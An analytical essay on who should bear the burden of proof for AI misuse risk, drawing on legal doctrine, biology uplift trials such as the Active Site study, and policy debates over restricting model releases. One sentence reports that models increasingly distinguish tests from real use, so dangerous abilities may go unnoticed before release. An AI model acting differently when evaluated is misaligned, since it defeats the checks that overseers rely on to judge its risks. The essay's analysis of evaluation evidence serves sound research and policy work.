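# Who Bears the Burden of Proof for Future AI Misuse Risks

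## What it means to bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. Courts apply it, and debaters and scientists have similar rules. In AI policy, the rule matters most for misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Companies and governments have to release or restrict AI systems before anyone knows how large that risk is.

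Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. Experts forecast that models like it will help attackers. In the best available trial, a laboratory experiment that compared people working with and without AI, researchers found no statistically significant effect. The forecasts may be wrong, and the trial may have been too small or used a model that was too old. The company must still release the new model or hold it back, and either decision will go against one side even though the other has not proved its case.

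Companies have already faced similar decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models would give such help. The developers treated the doubt as a reason to add safeguards but not to withhold the models, which partly answers the question of who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

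### The terms of the dispute

A decision-maker can err by acting against a danger that turns out not to exist (a false alarm) or by failing to act against one that turns out to be real (a missed harm). In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) draws a parallel distinction for courts, between wrongly holding someone liable and wrongly letting someone off, and treats the strictness of the proof requirement as what sets the balance between these two errors.

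Much of the evidence about misuse concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, lists conflicting uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK government's AI testing institute defines it in terms of what bad actors could do. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve human performance. To address this inconsistency, the guidelines offer a template in which a claim about uplift names the people and the task, the size of the change and its margin of error, the study period, and the alternative that the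 comparison group had. A claim that can't be stated in this form usually goes beyond what the study behind it supports.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools make possible. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer first estimates the risk if it does not deploy its AI assistant, based on how long an attack would take a novice and how willing novices are to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with the assistant deployed and its safeguards in place, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

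How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the starting point. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. A developer who starts from today's world, with rival models already on sale, may conclude that its own model adds almost nothing, while an analyst who starts from attackers without AI finds a large effect for the same model, even if they agree on every fact.

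A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one company's threshold, which a model crosses when it gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" toward producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The wording specifies what to compare the model against but not how much uplift is material, and the review faults the company for leaving that number out.

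### Four questions in one phrase

Someone who says that the burden of proof lies with the other side may mean any of four things:

- who has to supply the evidence, which lawyers call the burden of production;
- who has to convince the decision-maker, the burden of persuasion;
- how strong the evidence has to be, the standard of proof;
- what happens if nobody convinces anyone, the default.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the difference between production and persuasion decided whether claimants received benefits when the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge found the evidence on each side equally strong and awarded the benefits under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor.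 The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. Federal law put the "burden of proof" on whoever asks for an order, and the Department read the phrase as a duty to produce evidence. The majority held that in 1946, when Congress enacted the law, the phrase meant the duty to persuade, so a claimant had to lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

The same separation works for an AI model. Suppose a regulator wants to stop a release and has to persuade an independent panel that the model would give novices substantial help toward a weapon. The company must hand over its test results, the standard is "more likely than not", and the release goes ahead if the regulator fails. The panel hears all the evidence and puts the chance of substantial help at 60 percent, so the regulator wins. If the standard were 75 percent, a figure that, as Kaplow notes, some people loosely attach to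 the legal phrase "clear and convincing", the regulator would lose on the same evidence. If the company instead had to persuade the panel, to the same 75 percent standard, that the model would *not* give substantial help, the company would lose, because the panel puts the chance of that at only 40 percent. If an outside laboratory did the testing, the panel might see different evidence, but the same party would still have to persuade it. And if the regulator's failure led to a release for vetted customers only, losing would have much less serious consequences for the regulator.

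The default is the least independent of the four, since the party that must persuade is normally the one that wants a different outcome. But there is still a choice to make. If a company fails to prove its model safe, the model could stay off the market or be released with extra safeguards, which are very different outcomes for the company and for everyone else.

Who bears the burden of proof matters in more cases when the standard is stricter. Under "more likely than not", it matters only if the panel puts the probability at exactly 50 percent. Under a 75 percent standard, it matters whenever the panel's estimate is between 25 and 75 percent, because neither side could meet the standard. A panel could easily end up in that range if it had alarming forecasts on one side and an inconclusive trial on the other.

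Some AI proposals already set each component of the burden separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share the results of their own safety tests and that independent bodies later run tests too, so the burden of production would no longer fall on companies alone. Regulators could eventually refuse to authorise a potentially high-risk model unless the tests showed it to be acceptably safe, which keeps the burden of persuasion on those seeking to release it. If the tests didn't show this, regulators could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training instead of imposing a flat ban.

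### Debate, law and science

In ordinary argument, whoever asserts something must support it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) borrows an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, B opposes it, and M will invest only if convinced that the investment will be profitable. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money and A loses, even if B says nothing. Wigmore called A's risk of losing in this way the "risk of nonpersuasion".

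The example works because only A is asking for anything and because M can safely do nothing. Neither is true in a dispute over an AI release. One side claims that the model will help attackers, the other claims that it is safe enough to sell, and each can present its claim as a mere denial of the other's. Holding the model back also deprives people of whatever medical, scientific or everyday use they would have made of it. Each side can then fall into a style of argument that the same paper describes, drawing on Gaskins, a critic of burden-shifting: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

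In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) distinguish the duty to *have* good evidence for a view from the duty to *present* arguments for it, which helps explain why the debating rule fails here. The duty to present arguments can fall unevenly even among people who want only the truth. For example, someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct must give a reason, while someone who accepts it need not. The duty to have evidence falls evenly as long as truth is the only aim, but it becomes uneven when the discussion serves some further purpose, such as deciding what to do. A person considering an action that would be very dangerous if a certain claim were false should have stronger evidence for that claim. So a scientist can consistently think that a model probably gives attackers no real help and that the company does not yet know enough to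 release it.

Courts face a problem closer to that of AI, since they too must decide while in doubt. Under a Massachusetts decision of 1833 that the U.S. Supreme Court later followed, the party with the burden of persuasion keeps it throughout the case. Once that party has made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody answers it, the duty to produce evidence passes to the opponent. A regulator could apply the same rule, so that a worrying test result would oblige the developer to respond, but the regulator would still bear the burden of persuasion.

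The standard of proof also varies with the kind of case. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, or proof that the claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and so bears almost all of the risk.

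*Addington* is a better guide than most cases because it was partly about the future, while most trials concern something that has already happened. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous to himself or others. The Court held that a preponderance of the evidence put too much of the risk of error on him, and required an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. It declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, which suits "specific, knowable facts", because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove future danger that way. Similarly, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt of future AI misuse would settle the matter before anyone looked at the evidence, and so would requiring a developer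 to prove to that standard that nobody will ever misuse its model.

Another reason the Court did not require the criminal standard was that doctors, family and friends would go on observing the patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. Whether a company can correct a mistaken AI release depends on how it released the model. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files anyone may download.

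Kaplow draws the line between past and future more generally. A court's judgment of past acts affects other people's future conduct by deterring harmful acts and sometimes harmless ones. A body that licenses future conduct decides directly whether that conduct will take place, and a fixed 50 percent rule suits that decision badly. A doctor deciding whether to operate, for example, should consider what the operation might do to a healthy patient as well as the chance of disease. An examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary driver's licence. How much more depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and Kaplow works out this relation formally. The default that applies before a decision also varies. People may not drive until they pass a test, but they may go about their lives until the state makes a case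 for civil commitment. No general legal rule settles which of these situations an unreleased AI model resembles.

Scientists have a convention that resembles a burden of proof. A trial of uplift normally starts from the null hypothesis that access to AI makes no difference. Researchers reject this hypothesis only if a result at least as extreme as theirs would be rare were it true, usually occurring less than 5 percent of the time. For new claims about the effects of AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a cut-off of 0.5 percent, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. If a result at least as extreme would occur 2 percent of the time under the null hypothesis, the finding is statistically significant under the usual cut-off but not under the stricter one. The data do not determine which cut-off to use.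 For a trial of a given size, the stricter cut-off makes a real effect easier to miss, so a policymaker who adopts it as a rule for action accepts more missed harms in return for fewer false alarms, perhaps without noticing. The guidelines recommend reporting the size of an effect and grading the evidence for it as suggestive, strong or very strong, rather than sorting results into significant and not significant.

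A bias toward concluding "no effect" does little harm in a laboratory, where researchers can suspend judgement and run another study. A company with a finished model can't suspend judgement, because waiting for another study is itself a decision to delay release. Its evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The guidelines treat a single trial as informative about one particular combination of model, people and task, and AI systems change faster than researchers can run trials on them. Testing the newest model directly only partly solves this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

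### Four views

There are four competing views on what should happen in these conditions. They do not all answer the same question, and a person can hold more than one of them.

The evidence-first view is that those who want a costly restriction must first show good evidence of harm. The precautionary view is that developers must show their systems are safe. It is named after the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this view and asks developers to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The cost-benefit view favors neither side by default and bases the standard of proof on how much damage false alarms and missed harms would do.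 The de minimis view is that some risks are too small to deserve regulation, whoever bears the burden.

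## What studies of AI misuse have measured and what a null result rules out

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people build biological weapons, because a realistic test would be dangerous and illegal. They instead use proxy tasks, such as harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, or written problems about dangerous viruses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that performance on a proxy task does not always predict what people would do in the real setting. The fullest evidence from proxy tasks concerns biology rather than cyberattacks, and the largest laboratory trial there produced a null result, meaning it found no statistically significant effect.

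### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology, brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

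Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they could not ask other people for help. Everyone received four hours of general training in using AI before being assigned to groups. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

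Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would turn up about three times in four. It should not be read as a 76 percent chance that AI has no effect.

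The secondary results tended to favor the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI. This difference was just short of significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which is significant at the usual 5 percent cut-off (P = 0.025) but not at the 0.5 percent cut-off that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group had completed the step in 21 cases.

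Because so few people finished everything, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The pooled estimates draw on many more successes than the nine in the main comparison, so they are more informative about small benefits. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to improve the estimates for the others. The results suggest that AI probably helped these novices somewhat with individual tasks, but the trial can't establish whether it helped them finish.

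### What a trial of this size could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and because few participants in either group succeeded, the trial lost most of its power.

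The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the AI group would average only about ten. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, the researchers' test would detect a true doubling only about 29 percent of the time. The researchers calculated a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, rather than the rate, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from this starting point, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group. For a 95 percent chance, it would need roughly 440.

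So a null result was the likeliest outcome even if AI doubled novices' success. That doesn't make the trial uninformative, because a null result can still be much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. For any assumed success rates *p* (without AI) and *q* (with AI), the probability of the observed counts is proportional to

*p*⁵ (1 − *p*)⁷¹ × *q*⁴ (1 − *q*)⁷³

because five people succeeded and 71 failed in one group, while four succeeded and 73 failed in the other. Dividing the value under one hypothesis by the value under another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour the first over the second.

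If AI has no effect, the success rate is the same with and without it, and the best-fitting rate is 9 out of 153, or 5.9 percent. If AI doubles the success rate, the best-fitting rates are 3.9 percent without AI and 7.8 percent with it. The observed counts are only about 2.6 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The same calculation works for larger effects. It also works for the prediction of a panel of forecasters and biology experts, surveyed before the results were known by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

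| Hypothesis | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles success | 3.9% (best fit) | 7.8% | 2.6 to 1 |
| AI triples success | 2.9% (best fit) | 8.6% | 7 to 1 |
| AI multiplies success by five | 1.9% (best fit) | 9.5% | 39 to 1 |
| The panel's median forecasts | 12% (fixed) | 27% (fixed) | about 856,000 to 1 |

The last row is overwhelming evidence against the specific forecast. If 27 percent of the AI group had succeeded, as predicted, about 21 people would have finished, but only four did. However, the forecast combined two predictions, that novices would do fairly well and that AI would multiply their success by 2.25. Most of the 856,000 comes from the first. If we keep the multiplier but lower the starting rate to the value that best fits the results (3.6 percent), the odds in favour of "no effect" fall to about 3.4 to 1. The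 trial showed that these tasks are far harder for novices than the panel expected, with or without AI. It gave much weaker evidence about whether AI roughly doubles a novice's chances.

The low figure for doubling also depends on letting the starting rate vary. If we knew that exactly 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, the data would favour "no effect" over doubling by about 13 to 1, but the rate is uncertain because the figure comes from five people. Future trials could narrow the range of plausible starting rates by adding new internet-only groups, even if the other group used a different model.

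A person who thought before the trial that "no effect" and "doubling" were the only possibilities, and equally likely, should afterwards give them about 72 and 28 percent. The 72 percent for no effect meets a "more likely than not" standard of proof but falls just short of a 75 percent standard, so on this evidence the choice between the two standards would decide who wins. A person who initially thought a doubling twice as likely as no effect would end at 56 percent for no effect.

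Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect a decision-maker cares about. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They set the threshold that high because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm in this field. The Active Site trial met that standard. A fivefold increase would raise novices' success rate from 6.6 to 33 percent, and a trial of this size would detect that about 99 percent of the time.

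Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run an equivalence test before anyone treats a non-significant result as reassuring. The researchers set in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Active Site's interval ends at 2.62, so it excludes a tripling of novices' success but not a doubling. The slightly narrower interval that equivalence tests normally use would still extend a little past 2. A developer who had to show that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success on these tasks by five could rely on this trial. The trial would not be enough for a developer who had to show that the models did not double it, or for a regulator who had to show that they did.

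The stricter 0.5 percent cut-off would have reduced the trial's chance of detecting a true doubling from about 29 percent to less than 10 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues instead favor larger samples and lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes, arguing that strict corrections can hide real risks.

### Studies that did find uplift

On computer-based tasks, novices with AI have done much better than novices without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or roughly three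 and a half times as high.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI averaged 0.277 out of 1, compared with 0.051 for novices without AI and 0.222 for experts without AI. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. They did no better than unassisted novices on one long virology exercise (0.534 against 0.582), possibly because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so AI no longer gave an advantage in finding it. About 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

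This study's design is weaker than Active Site's. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. The 47 people who did the coding exercises had scientific training and could program, so they were novices only in biology. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Still, the effect is large, it appears in seven of the eight sets, and the lower bound of the interval is well above 1.

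The two studies used overlapping models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model age can't explain why researchers found a large effect in one study and none in the other. A more likely explanation is the difference in tasks. Carrying out a laboratory procedure takes more than answering a question about it, and completing a chain of tasks requires succeeding at every one. Large relative gains can also leave absolute performance poor. Even with AI, Zhang's novices answered most questions incorrectly.

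Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers and governments must either show that deployed models do not meaningfully ease dangerous biology or put much stronger safeguards in place. Their results are a reason to ask developers for more evidence. Deciding against developers if the evidence stays inconclusive also requires an argument about how much harm each kind of error would do, which an experiment on question-answering cannot supply.

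Trained biologists have also planned better with AI. Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, though the graders judged no plan fully viable. Anthropic ran the trial on its own model. The participants did not carry out their plans, so the evidence is closer to Zhang's than to Active Site's, but it extends the finding of uplift on written tasks to people who already know the subject.

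Earlier planning studies found little effect from AI. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans that people drew up with and without AI and found no significant difference in how viable they were, although some participants struggled with models that refused to answer. That year OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher and students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was significant. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten novices did lab work, also found no significant difference. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old and most of the samples were too small to rule out effects that a policymaker would care about.

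### Novices, experts and benchmarks

The Active Site trial tested only one scenario, in which people without training use AI to acquire laboratory skills. Graduate students and working virologists start with more training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask a model precise questions and recognise wrong answers, which novices often cannot. Better models should therefore help trained people first, and a policy that waits for a trial to show novice uplift may act only after experts have already gained it. However, untrained people vastly outnumber biologists, so even modest uplift for novices could add more potential attackers than a large uplift for experts. Neither consideration justifies applying the trial's result to experts.

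The trial's conditions also differ from a real attempt, and some of the differences could overstate the risk while others could understate it. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, while a real attacker would have to find both. The participants worked on separate tasks and never had to join them into a complete project. For these reasons, even a large positive result would not have shown that novices could produce a dangerous virus. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask people for advice, and use tools that others had built on top of the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

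The strongest lesson of the null result is that a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions developers use to compare models, does not show that a model will give novices much practical help. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most of the forecasters expected novices with access to o3 to do far better in a laboratory than novices with a search engine, and they were wrong by a wide margin. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

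One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing a thing or watching someone else do it. If that is what holds them back, better models will not help much, and the null result may hold for years. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, tested this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on a part of the work that participants could do entirely on a computer: choosing the right components and method before starting one of the core tasks.

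According to the original records, 60 people in the AI group reached this stage, 56 of them requested the right components, and only 12 completed the task. These figures suggested that 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the bench, but the notebooks show that many participants had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people were using wrong components and four more had the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21.

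The 41 percent figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do with a correct plan, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan. But they also found that the models had often given wrong advice, which considerably weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. It also means that the benchmarks had overstated how much the models could help novices, even in work done on a computer. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. Because the null result came partly from bad advice, it is weak evidence about models that give better advice. Only a trial with people can measure how much more often novices would succeed with the newer models.

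Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. As people grow more used to AI, the same models could provide more uplift than they did in 2025. But the evidence for this is mixed. In Active Site's trial, participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better on the cell-growing task. More use is not the same as more skilful use, but if unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle, these participants would probably have done at least slightly better.

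### Why trials lag behind releases

For most of the Active Site trial, participants used models that were already on the market when it began in June 2025. The last session took place on 22 August, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which is too little time for an eight-week trial, even without recruitment and analysis.

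Finding people to run the trial was harder than finding the money. A team of four worked on it full-time for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark on which o3 did well and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so once researchers have recruited participants, they can add a second model cheaply. Studies of experts would be much harder to arrange, because there are fewer experts to recruit and researchers would have to decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before.

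The delay matters more now because companies can no longer rely on quick benchmark tests for reassurance. While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a company could cite the scores as evidence that its model was not yet dangerous. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer rule out danger, and the Active Site result shows that high scores don't establish much practical uplift either. A company with the burden of production could once have met it with an afternoon of testing, but it may now need evidence that it can't gather before the model becomes obsolete.

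Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would keep full trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level. The METR post suggests a similar plan, with large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. Both plans depend on a stable relation between scores and uplift, which researchers can estimate only from a series of trials. One large laboratory trial provides a single data point, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

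The twice-yearly schedule also assumes that a company can act on bad results after releasing a model. If a spring trial shows that a model released in winter gives novices real help, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The METR post makes exceptions for irreversible releases and for cases where the stakes between trials are too high. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

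## The view that those who would restrict AI must first show evidence of harm

Studies so far show that AI helps people with written problems in biology, but not whether it helps novices in a laboratory. People who hold the evidence-first view think that governments should not yet impose costly restrictions on the basis of this evidence. They place the burden of persuasion on whoever wants a restriction, so if the evidence stays inconclusive, the AI model can be released.

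Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". Advocates of restrictive policies cite high estimates of risk to justify limiting people's freedom, so they must defend those estimates. The argument rests on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, a government that acts on a forecast owes an explanation to the people it restricts.

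### Why ask for evidence first

A restriction on AI has drawbacks from the day it takes effect, whether or not the feared harm is real. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. They consider a measure more "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it. A ban on releasing a capable model has at least the first two, since it keeps the model from everyone who would use it well to stop the few who would misuse it.

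Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is encryption. The U.S. government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, proposed that every product include a way in for investigators, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. They estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a restriction would gain little time.

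Encryption shows that a restriction can do lasting damage, but one case cannot show how often that happens. The "certain costs" of restriction are also less certain than the argument suggests. Every restriction has some drawbacks, but their size varies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits people lose when policies limit access to AI. A six-week delay and a permanent ban on downloadable models hardly call for the same evidence.

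Another argument is that people can imagine more dangers than any government could guard against. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if two forecasters announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence before acting. They ask the same of numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, which they think have no sound basis. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the doubt.

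This argument is weaker against misuse than against the danger Narayanan and Kapoor mainly had in mind, that AI systems might turn catastrophically against their makers' intentions. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. They object to treating it as an AI risk, because the best defences, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, work with or without AI. People who worry about AI-assisted attacks can also describe the steps involved and test some of them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that novices with AI answered biology questions far better. Unlike the alien landing, this risk therefore meets a demand for *some* evidence, and the remaining dispute is about how much is enough.

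A government that does not know how a harm would come about may also regulate the wrong thing. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a main reason for vetoing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, in September 2024. The bill's requirements included annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, detailed safety protocols and incident reports, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also warned that leaving out smaller, specialised models could give the public a "false sense of security", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

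The Active Site trial gives this worry some support in biology. Its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. If obtaining them is the main obstacle, a government might prevent more harm by screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, than by restricting chatbots. But the trial did not test how hard the materials are to get, and a government can do both.

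### Evidence before which policies?

Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he wanted rules to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI systems' abilities and risks are heading. He enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers to help produce one, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

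Some researchers demand strong evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not want governments to do nothing. Others come close to demanding proof of harm before any policy. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center, dismissed action on discrimination by AI as "a solution in search of a problem". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the best-known reply to the evidence-first view, quotes both of these statements and the sentence from Bommasani's group.

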